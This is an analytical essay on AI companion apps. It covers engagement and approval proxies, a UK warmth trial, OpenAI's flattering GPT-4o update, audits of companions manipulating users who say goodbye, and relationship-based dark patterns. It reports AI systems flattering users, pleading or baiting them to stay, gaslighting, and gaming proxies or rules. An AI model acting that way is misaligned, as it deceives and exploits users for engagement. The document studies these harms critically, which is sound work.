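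Bloom writes in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem* (2025) that refusing to explore companions can seem "almost cruel" to people who have nobody else. He told Nautilus in *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) that the risks of chatbots should be compared with those of human company. Some people become depressed after talking to a chatbot, but some do after talking to a therapist or their mother, so he would compare how often each happens.

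Yet Bloom also gives one of the best arguments against companions for everyone else. Loneliness, like hunger, is a signal that something needs to change. It can make people text a friend, or notice that they have been boring company. If a companion removed the feeling, they might never learn from it. An old person who can't act on the signal suffers for nothing, but a teenager can act on it and has the most to learn. The month-long trials suggest that companions don't remove loneliness for long, which weakens this worry. But even brief relief could matter if it comes when someone would otherwise have rung a friend.

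Other critics consider effects beyond the individual user. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that people will stop asking others for empathy and stop giving it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests that human empathy is valuable partly because it is a sign that someone is likely to support us later. A friend who sits up with you after a breakup shows that they might also help you move out, but a chatbot's effortless sympathy is no evidence of later help. Still, this doesn't justify stopping the divorced man, because he may know exactly what he is giving up.

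Respect for adults' choices therefore favours letting him have his AI partner. It also favours stopping the woman's chat at midnight if she has asked the app to, even when she would otherwise continue until 2 a.m., because she chose the limit and can change it the next day. The decision is harder when a company guesses what users would want without asking them. The company should then prefer changes that leave every option open, such as having the companion say goodnight without pleading with the user to stay. Children need more protection because they have had less chance to learn what the alternatives are like.

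### How to ask users

The simplest method is to ask people how they feel about a conversation as soon as it ends. Companies get far fewer survey answers than usage records, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that a small number can be enough to tell what kind of product they have. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the product is probably valuable but too hard to stop using. Immediate ratings are limited because people give them while the pleasure is fresh and before any harm has appeared. People can also feel driven to continue after they have stopped enjoying the conversation.

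Asking the next morning captures the chat's downside, but it can overstate regret. A tired woman may remember the alarm clock better than the comfort she felt at midnight, or say she regrets the chat because she thinks she ought to. Asking both at night and in the morning would show how much her answers differ, and asking again at the weekend, when she is rested, might show which answer lasts.

Companies can also ask users how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the "much harder to leave" row, the user wanted five exchanges and had ten. But a company should not simply minimize this gap, because an app that nobody opens has no regretted use, and the warmer companion in the table gives its user more benefit overall despite one unwanted exchange.

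Another test is to have the app suggest a break. If many people then leave, they were probably continuing out of inertia. They might also leave because the suggestion spoiled a good conversation, so it helps to check whether they come back later and are glad of the pause. If more users choose to turn on break reminders after an update, that suggests the update made the product harder to leave without making it better.

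To learn about users' longer-term wishes, an app can ask new users what they hope will be different in six months. People tend to give admirable answers, as they do when they tell a gym they will come four times a week. A user who writes "make more friends" may really want someone to talk to after work. Asking what users would give up for a goal, such as two evenings a week, gives a better idea of what they want. The app should repeat the question after a break, show users their earlier answers and let them explain any change.

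The companion itself should not ask any of these questions. Kirk and colleagues point out that users may feel indebted to an AI or want to please it, and someone who would criticize an app on an anonymous form may be unable to tell their AI girlfriend that they regret meeting her.

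## What engagement and approval ratings teach a companion to do

Companies can't look up what their users would want on reflection, so they use proxies that are easier to count, such as thumbs-up ratings or renewed subscriptions. Approval and engagement are reasonable proxies up to a point, since people tend to dislike a useless product and stop using it. They become less reliable when a company uses them to choose among thousands of possible replies, because some replies score higher without helping the user more.

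### How a companion comes to pursue a proxy

Companions learn part of their behavior from approval ratings during training. People rate a chatbot's replies, or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get high predicted ratings. If users give slightly higher ratings to replies that take their side in a quarrel, the chatbot will learn to side with them, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even carefully collected ratings from professional raters encourage sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

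Developers also use proxies to choose between finished versions. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. OpenAI runs A/B tests of engagement time and thumbs-up ratings before a release, according to Interconnects. A version that is merely harder to leave can score higher in such a test while doing users less good, as in the two-selves model. Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement.

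Companion apps also make more money by keeping users engaged. Advertising earns more the longer people stay, subscriptions bring in money for as long as people renew, and limits on free messages bring in money when people pay to continue. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps, including Replika and Nomi, in November 2025. All five sold subscriptions and used virtual currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent. Three gave users some of this currency the first time they opened the app each day. One, HiWaifu, played a full-screen advertisement whenever the user opened a chat. Replika showed the user's own companion in the background of its subscription page.

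Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns, which are designs that benefit a company at its users' expense. The count includes advertisements and rewards for inviting friends, and the researchers disagreed about whether some of these were manipulative or just marketing. The count also doesn't measure how strongly the designs affect users. To measure that, researchers have to vary a companion's behaviour and follow the people who use it.

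### The UK trial of warm and cold AI

Between April and June 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

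The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking replies. They added or subtracted it in different amounts to set the AI's warmth at five levels. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates.

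Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to do it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. Each week, they also asked how sad people felt that their conversations had finished. They called this separation distress and used it as their main measure of attachment and as their measure of wanting. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

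| Measure | Lead of warm AI over cold AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session | 11 |
| Engagingness, twentieth session | 4 |
| Likeability, average over the month | 5 |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | 0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10 |
| Separation distress | 6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 |

About half of the fall in warm AI's lead came from people tiring of it, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold versions. Separation distress rose over the same weeks, slightly faster among users of warm AI. Tiring of an AI while growing more attached to it need not be a bad sign, because excitement also fades in human friendships as attachment grows. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas participants felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was steeper with warm AI.

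Appeal and attachment both peaked at the second-warmest setting and fell at the warmest, where the AI's displays of emotion and claims to have lived a life may have put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from the neutral setting to the warmest. If they are right, ordinary assistants were already moving towards the setting that produces the most attachment.

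A month of use did not discernibly improve emotional or social health. Warm AI put people in a slightly better mood than cold AI just after a chat, but this advantage shrank too. By the end, the two groups' emotional health differed by less than 0.05 SD in either direction, and any difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated policy, but no worse than people who had only one session. The comparison with single sessions is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or many.

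The researchers also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. That share is unremarkable on its own, because a quarter of people would be in this group by chance if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other.

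The difference between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given warm AI instead of cold, about one more showed the dependency pattern, though that result would be borderline on a standard two-sided test. The evidence is stronger for warm AI combined with personal conversations, which is most like a real companion. The figure there was one in 11.

### Why first-session ratings mislead

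Suppose a company compares a warm version with a cold one by asking people to rate a single conversation. The warm version leads by 11 points, so the company chooses it, but most of that advantage fades. The lead averaged 7.4 points over the month, which means the single rating overestimates the benefit by about half. It is also almost three times the lead in the twentieth session.

Testing for longer would not by itself change the company's choice, since people still found warm AI more engaging at the twentieth session. But if the company judged that the extra distress and reliance caused by warmth outweighed any engagement lead of less than 6 points, the warm version would pass a test on the first day and fail one on the twentieth. Sycophancy is another harm. On standard tests, the model's average sycophancy score was 37% at an extremely cold setting and 89% at an extremely warm one, though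 both settings were outside the range that participants used.

Ratings and attachment peaked at about the same level of warmth, so a company that kept adjusting warmth to get the best ratings would also end up near the level where attachment was strongest. This could happen even if the company never measured attachment or wanted to increase it.

These results may not apply to people who seek out a companion. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so their daily attendance doesn't show that they wanted to talk to the AI. They also couldn't show attachment by talking late into the night. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but warm AI as a whole did not make this more likely. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the AI and a small income. Pay can't explain the gap between warm and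 cold AI, because both groups received it. Someone who spends three hours a night with a partner they designed might tire of it more slowly than these participants did, or become far more dependent.

### The GPT-4o episode

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the update went wrong in much the way one would expect from the trial. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to the post-mortem quoted by Willison (2025). Users soon complained that the model flattered them. By OpenAI's account, quoted by Knox and colleagues, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

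OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the model's main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the update's changes together weakened that signal's influence. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the problem worse. Four days after the update, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The company took 24 hours to restore an earlier version.

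Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but that the favourable A/B results persuaded the company to go ahead. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on the same kind of approval that had helped distort the model, and users who reward flattery in training will also approve of it in a test.

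We can't tell from this episode how much the ratings were at fault, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the company also admitted it had not made personal advice a main focus of its safety work, though more people had begun to ask for it. Flattery could do more damage when someone asks whether to leave their husband than when they ask about a business plan.

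### What companions reply to a goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation in companion apps concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user. It held 200 conversations in each of six apps, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. The researchers counted the replies in which the companion tried to make the user stay.

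| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The published average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described holding the user back.

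Rauh and colleagues saw similar replies when they told each of their five apps that they would unsubscribe and delete it. Most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation, and Nomi's companion begged the user not to go. They sent only one such message to each app, which is too few to estimate how often these replies occur.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The AI gave a randomly assigned reply, and people could leave or keep talking. After a plain farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the AI said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. They stayed for 42 seconds when it pleaded that it existed only for them, and for 63 seconds when it described grabbing their arm.

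When the AI promised one more thing, people stayed because they were curious. Its other replies drew extra messages partly by making people angry, and enjoyment explained neither effect. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving. In 43%, the person answered politely, and some people comforted the AI. In a second experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

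The experiment shows that engagement can rise sixfold without people enjoying the conversation any more. But participants stayed only an extra minute, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment can't show that a manipulative farewell keeps a tired user up for hours or brings them back the next day.

Recognizing these tactics may not be enough to protect users. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who identified manipulative designs still reported being influenced by them. It also cites DarkBench, a test in which roughly half of conversations across 14 language models contained dark patterns, so the problem extends beyond companion apps.

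### Patterns that exploit the wish for a relationship

Older dark patterns rely on errors of judgement, such as overvaluing something because a countdown timer makes it look scarce. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes patterns that exploit the impulses people use to build friendships, such as the urge to make up after a quarrel. It identifies seven of them, drawing on chat logs, interviews and the researchers' own test conversations.

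| Pattern | Example | How it could earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | Accusing the user of not really loving the chatbot | Arguments use up free messages |
| Isolating | Claiming that family or friends won't understand | The user comes to depend on a paid product |
| Manufacturing intimacy | Treating an ordinary remark as a brave confession | Attachment sells subscriptions, and disclosures help target advertising |
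| Endless coaxing | Ending every reply with another question | Longer chats show more advertisements |
| Soliciting care | Asking the user not to abandon it | The user buys virtual gifts |
| Excessive validation | Praising someone's habit of giving up as wisdom | The user keeps paying for praise |
| Gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement) | Persuading a user to stop taking medication | The user pays for guidance they no longer trust themselves to find |

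Most of the last column is conjecture about what companies could do. Baiting has some direct support from the interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. One woman said her AI boyfriend angrily blocked her when they argued, and that winning him back used up her daily free messages, so she then had to pay.

Interviews with users can't show that a company planned this, or even that training for engagement caused it. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the character description. A company is still responsible for what its product says to a frightened 21-year-old, but the fix would be different if the cause was the persona rather than training that rewarded long chats.

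These problems also arise outside romance. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. Posts about AI soulmates were associated with emotional manipulation and strong attachment. But disruption to people's lives and offline relationships came up more often with companions that acted as coaches or guardians, even though users credited these with practical benefits. These findings come from what people chose to post, so they can't show that coaching caused the disruption.

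### Which causes are still hypotheses

Knox and colleagues offer the fullest account of how such behaviour might arise and what harm it might do. They describe 18 potentially harmful traits and analyse four in detail:

- The relationship has no natural end, so a user may feel guilty about ever stopping.
- The company can discontinue or change the companion, leaving its users to grieve.
- The companion acts like an anxious, jealous partner.
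- The companion seems vulnerable, so users feel they must protect it, perhaps even from being shut down for safety reasons.

For each trait, the paper suggests possible causes, such as commercial incentives or training for engagement, and possible harms, such as weaker human relationships. It presents all these causal links as hypotheses for others to test. Some of the traits are well documented. Apps send clingy messages when users say goodbye, and users have mourned discontinued models. But nobody has shown that training for engagement makes companions clingy, or that a clingy companion leads its user to see less of their friends.

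There are other plausible causes of clinginess. Language models are trained on stories and forum posts full of jealous lovers, and designers may want a character to seem believable. Some users ask for it, and Character.AI hosts a character called "possessive boyfriend". The farewell audit does not settle whether commercial incentives are to blame. Flourish, which had no manipulative farewells, is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which fits that idea, but it is only one app. Among the three apps that carried advertising, the rate of manipulative farewells ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz, so advertising can't be the whole explanation.

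### When retention and users' interests coincide

Companies can reply that short sessions and first impressions are the wrong things to measure, and that a business planning for the long run has to treat its users well. If a companion makes people miserable, they will eventually leave and tell their friends. The fading appeal of warm AI partly supports this reply, since a company that followed users for months would see less reason to make its companion so warm.

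De Freitas and colleagues tested part of the argument by showing 1,137 Americans a farewell from an imaginary app and asking whether they would consider quitting it. On a scale from 0 to 100, intent to quit averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 43 after the curiosity hook, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the description of physical restraint. The curiosity hook had also kept people talking longest in the earlier experiment. If real users behave similarly, companies trying to retain them would drop the cruder tactics but keep the hook.

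Retention is a good guide when users can tell whether a product helps them and can easily leave if it doesn't. A man who rehearses difficult conversations with a companion every week, and keeps paying because he and his wife now argue less, is probably well served. Retention is less reliable if he doesn't notice a slow harm, such as losing touch with friends over three years, or doesn't connect it with the app. He may also find it painful to leave because the companion knows his whole history and he would miss it. His renewal would then be evidence that he wants the companion, but in the UK trial wanting sometimes grew while liking declined.

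The interests of company and user also diverge when a companion helps a user so well that he no longer needs it. If a companion costs £10 a month, a lonely user who makes friends and cancels after three months pays £30, while one who stays lonely and subscribes for two years pays £240. The company would earn as much from the first user only if his recommendation brought in seven more customers who each paid £30. Its retention figures would count him as a lost customer, the same as someone who left because he disliked the product.

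## Choosing an objective and turning it into behaviour

A user who makes friends and stops using the app lowers retention, so a company that optimizes for retention needs a better objective. The table compares seven candidates. Each tracks something users care about, but a system could raise its score on any of them without doing users more good.

| Objective | What it captures | Data it needs | How a system could game it |
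|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | Whether people find the product worth opening | Usage logs | Make conversations harder to leave |
| Ratings after a chat | How the conversation felt | A tap on the screen | Flatter users and agree with them |
| Satisfaction weeks later | Regret, and benefits that take time to appear | Surveys, including of people who quit | Change what users want |
| Progress on goals the user set | What this person hopes will change | Written goals and honest reports of progress | Steer users towards easy goals |
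| Measured loneliness | A problem many users want solved | A loneliness scale, given at fixed times | Lower users' expectations of other people |
| Amount of human contact | Whether users see more or less of people | Time diaries or phone data | Nag users, or drop those who have nobody |
| Written standard of conduct | How the companion treats people | Sampled conversations and someone to judge them | Keep to the letter of the rules |

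### A cancelled date

Suppose a lonely man tells his AI companion, the night before a first date, that he will cancel the date so that he can keep talking to it. The companion could welcome the news, ask what has changed or tell him to go. The best reply depends partly on things he may not have told it, such as whether he is only nervous or the woman sent him a string of nasty messages that afternoon.

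If the company rewards minutes of conversation, the reply that scores best is to welcome the news. He might then talk for two more hours tonight and three tomorrow, whereas a quick goodnight would end the session. The incentive is stronger over a year, because a girlfriend would take up many of his evenings. Training could produce a companion that discourages dating even if nobody at the company wanted that.

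A companion optimized for ratings after a chat would tend to tell him that he deserves a quiet night and that she will understand, because he would feel relieved and give a thumbs-up. If it asked what had changed, his nerves might return and he might give a lower rating. Ratings do help identify some real faults. For example, he would rightly mark the companion down if it lectured him about commitment.

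Asking the man weeks later how satisfied he is takes account of how things turned out. By then he may be glad he went, or wish he had. But he may also have had 40 other conversations with the companion, and we can't tell from his answer which of them helped, so delayed surveys are better for comparing whole versions of a companion than for grading single replies. A company could give two versions to randomly chosen users and survey everyone a month later. A simple comparison would need about 1,570 people per version to detect a difference of 0.1 SD reliably. The largest apps could manage this, since Replika and Character.AI each have millions of active users, according to Knox and colleagues. The survey has to reach people who deleted the app, or a version could score well by driving unhappy users away. A companion could also score well by making the man care less about dating, so that he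 has nothing to regret.

A companion that optimizes for progress on his own goals would favour the date if he had told the app that he wanted to find a girlfriend. If he only wanted someone to talk to after work, it would have no reason to object to his skipping the date. User-set goals are attractive mainly because two men could send the same message at 11 p.m. and need different replies. But a goal such as "two dates a month" could lead the companion to push him towards a woman who frightens him. A companion could also suggest goals that are easy to meet by chatting, such as "open up more", so users should write their goals in their own words.

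If a company optimizes for reduced loneliness, its results will depend on when it asks users how lonely they feel. A user who has stayed to talk will probably feel less lonely at midnight, but the month-long trials give little reason to expect the relief to last. A companion could also lower a user's loneliness score by making them want less from other people.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how a single measure could mislead. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria asked 167 university students to read about using a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or robotic. Those who read about the emotionally intelligent one scored higher on psychological wellbeing, which includes mood and self-esteem, but lower on social wellbeing, which covers relationships with people. A feeling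 of closeness to the chatbot accounted for both differences. The students only imagined using the chatbot, so the results show what they expected, not the effects of actual use. But if the pattern holds in actual use, a company that measured only mood would choose the chatbot that weakens relationships with people.

A companion rewarded for the time its users spend with other people would favour the date, whoever the woman is, because an hour of insults over dinner counts as much as an hour with an old friend. It might bring up the date every few minutes or refuse to talk until he agrees to go. It might also raise its average by driving away users who have little human contact. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 users spend an hour a day with people and the other 20, who are housebound, average five minutes. The overall average is 49 minutes. If the companion treats the housebound users so coldly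 that they leave, the average rises to 60, although nobody is seeing more people.

The company can prevent this by continuing to count everyone who signed up and comparing them with people randomly assigned another version. It would still have to deal with the nagging. It would also need intrusive data, because few people will fill in a diary every day and the easy alternative is to track where their phones go and whose phones are nearby.

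A written standard sets rules for the companion's conduct rather than its results. It could forbid the companion to tell a user that it will be miserable if he goes on a date. That rules out one bad reply but does not identify the best of the others. A companion can also follow a rule literally while defeating its purpose. One forbidden to beg him to stay can instead promise to tell him a secret tomorrow evening, and one required to encourage human contact can add the same sentence to every message.

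Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training to describe the intended values of its chatbot, Claude. For example, they worry that teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic would teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. They generally prefer judgement to strict rules, except where mistakes would be severe or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. That favours giving a companion a few firm limits rather than a long rulebook.

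### What developers say they aim at

None of the three developers discussed here says it wants to maximize time chatting. Askell and colleagues accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", but do not want Claude to flatter users or encourage engagement that isn't in the users' interest. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. For the man with the date, this would mean taking his loneliness seriously without treating the cancellation as good news.

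The constitution asks Claude to weigh a person's immediate wishes, autonomy and long-term wellbeing, and warns against paternalism. It sets no score for Claude to maximize. Relying on judgement allows for unusual cases, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. If Claude helped the man write his cancellation message, an outsider might struggle to tell whether it had followed the constitution.

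OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects those it helps to subscribe long term. Someone who returns every night could be doing so because ChatGPT helps him or because he has stopped seeing anyone else.

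OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it includes a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide whether the man's late-night chat is beneficial. The Spec also covers the model rather than the whole product, so an app could use a well-behaved model and still keep drawing him back with notifications.

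OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage with an example similar to that of the date. The passage warns against optimizing for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. It should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. By that standard, ChatGPT could ask the man whether he will be glad tomorrow that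 he cancelled, but could not act as if he had agreed to go.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The case of the date is difficult because the man wants two incompatible things, company tonight and a girlfriend eventually. Being faithful to his intentions does not settle which should count for more.

In the TED talk *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Replika founder Eugenia Kuyda argued for measuring AI's success by happiness and flourishing rather than clicks and screen time. Replika defines flourishing as close relationships, life satisfaction, purpose and mental health, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). Kuyda also warned that a companion optimized for engagement would leave people lonelier and less likely to form human relationships.

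Her proposal covers more of what matters than any single measure, but averaging its four parts would let gains in some hide a loss in another. Suppose a user starts with 6 out of 10 on each. If life satisfaction and mental health rise to 8, close relationships fall to 3 and the fourth score stays the same, the average rises to 6.25. A company could prevent this by rejecting any version that makes relationships worse. It would also have to decide whether the companion itself counts as a close relationship. If it does, the company can raise the score by making users more attached to the app.

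### What their products do

These statements show what companies want the public, and perhaps their own staff, to expect, but they are weak evidence of how the products behave. In the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika's companions often tried to keep users from leaving. Kuyda may be entirely sincere about building an app for flourishing, but that aim had not yet shaped what the app said at the end of a chat. Knox and colleagues also cite research in which Replika users felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion, and a report that some companions described themselves as hurt by or afraid of being left.

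OpenAI's record is mixed too. After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it reported no results. It also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. In March 2026 it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can produce unintended behaviour and cannot cover every situation. At the same time, it released a set of test scenarios that make it easier for outsiders to check its progress.

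In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media found after extensive testing that the product failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). This finding is about the whole product, so it doesn't show whether any one rule works, but it is a reason not to accept a list of safeguards as proof of safety.

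Anthropic warns in the constitution's preface that Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution also lets businesses that build on Claude give it a persona and change some of its default behaviour, within Anthropic's policies. A companion app built on Claude could therefore treat a lonely user differently than Anthropic's own app does.

### A combination that is harder to game

The most defensible target combines progress on goals the user set with the user's own judgement weeks later, preferably after some time away from the companion. The later judgement lets the user say that a goal was unwise or is out of date. That judgement can drift if the companion changes what the user wants, so the company needs the original goal as a record to compare it with. If the man wrote in March that he wanted a girlfriend and says in June that he no longer cares, the company should find out why.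 He may have made peace with being single, or the companion may have spent three months telling him that nobody else would understand him.

Measures of loneliness and human contact are more useful as warnings than as targets. If users of a new version start seeing less of their friends, the company should investigate before releasing it more widely. But it should not train the companion to improve either measure, since that would encourage the nagging and lowered expectations described above. Minutes of use and user ratings can also help find faults, such as a companion that people abandon after one rude reply.

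Manipulation and deception need firm limits rather than penalties, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. Suppose users later rate the effect on their lives of version A of a companion at 7.5 out of 10 and version B at 7.9, but B tries to manipulate people in 20% of goodbyes and A never does. If the company deducts 0.2 points for this, B still wins by 7.7 to 7.5. A firm limit rules out B whatever its score. B's score is also less trustworthy, because the manipulation may have influenced the ratings.

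Judgements that users make weeks after a conversation arrive too late to train a companion reply by reply. A company could train a second model to predict these judgements from conversations, as developers already do with approval ratings, and reward the companion for high predictions. This would be faster, but the prediction is another proxy, and the companion could learn to exploit its mistakes. The company would have to keep comparing the predictions with users' later judgements.

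Under this combination, the companion could mention that he had been looking forward to the date on Sunday and ask what has changed. It would neither celebrate the cancellation nor forbid it. If he is nervous, it could spend ten minutes helping him plan what to talk about, then say goodnight. If the woman has been sending him nasty messages, it could help him cancel politely. If he simply decides not to go, it should accept that and not bring it up again that night. It should never offer its supposed loneliness as a reason to stay.

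### From the objective to design choices

The next table lists defaults that follow from these principles. Adults could change most of them, but not the limits on manipulation and deception.

| Design choice | Default for adults | Default for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Attentive, but willing to disagree | Friendly, without acting as a best friend |
| Memory | Visible to the user and easy to delete | Little personal detail kept between chats |
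| Claims of feeling | None outside fiction the user asks for | None |
| Goodbyes | One short farewell | The same, with set hours when the app is closed |
| Romance | Off unless the user asks for it | Unavailable |
| Encouragement to see people | Linked to the user's goals and dropped if declined | On by default, including towards trusted adults |
| End of a product | Notice, a copy of the chats and time to adjust | The same, with help finding a person to talk to |

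The evidence supports moderate warmth, since a chatbot without empathy did little for loneliness, while the warmer versions in the UK trial increased attachment without improving emotional or social health. But designers most need to know whether a companion that listens kindly without claiming to have feelings would give as much comfort with less attachment. The trial can't show this because its warmer versions also claimed to have feelings.

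Lifelike features may strengthen the effects of a chatbot's warmth. In a second experiment described by Petrova, 350 students imagined either a text chatbot or one that appeared as a figure sitting beside them in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. The figure increased both the psychological benefit and the social harm of an emotionally intelligent chatbot. Because this study also relied on imagined use, it justifies testing such features carefully rather than banning them.

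Memory helps in the case of the date, because a companion that remembers Sunday's conversation knows that the man had been looking forward to it. But the companion can also use its memory to hold him to a wish he has outgrown, or to find the argument most likely to make him stay. OpenAI's updated Spec has several pages on this. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use information about a user without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. The case for letting users see and delete what a companion remembers rests on privacy and control rather than on trial evidence. The month-long trials did not test memory separately from a companion's other features.

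Developers disagree about how human an AI should seem. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, says ChatGPT should be warm without seeking emotional bonds. The company avoids giving it a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these could cause confusion and unhealthy dependence. Askell and colleagues write that it may be good for Claude to embrace some human-like qualities. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticize Anthropic for presenting an AI as something close to a person.

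A companion can avoid most of the harm by not using supposed feelings to influence the user's choices. This doesn't require settling whether AI could ever have feelings. Replika users have reported guilt, and people stayed longer when a companion pleaded with them as they said goodbye. Both findings support this limit. An adult who asks for a jealous lover in a story can have one. But if he cancels a real date because the character would be hurt, the companion should step out of the story and tell him that nobody will be hurt if he goes.

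Plain goodbyes have the best support of any choice in the table, because the evidence against manipulative ones comes from a randomized experiment. Plain goodbyes also have almost no downside for users. But in an emergency, such as when someone mentions suicide and then says goodnight, the companion should offer help before saying goodbye.

There is less evidence for break reminders. OpenAI's example is a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time to stop, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company gave no figures on how often people leave or whether they are glad they did. A reminder from the app seems better than one from the companion in character, which the user might take as rejection.

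The evidence on romance with AI companions comes from surveys and interviews, which cannot separate the effects of using a companion from differences in who chooses to use one. This evidence doesn't justify a ban for adults, but many singles say they would not date someone who uses a companion app, and users should know that before they start. Leaving romance off until a user asks for it also protects people who came for something else, such as help with a cover letter. Removing it later has drawbacks too. Replika's decision to limit erotic role-play caused a controversy, which Kuyda discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*.

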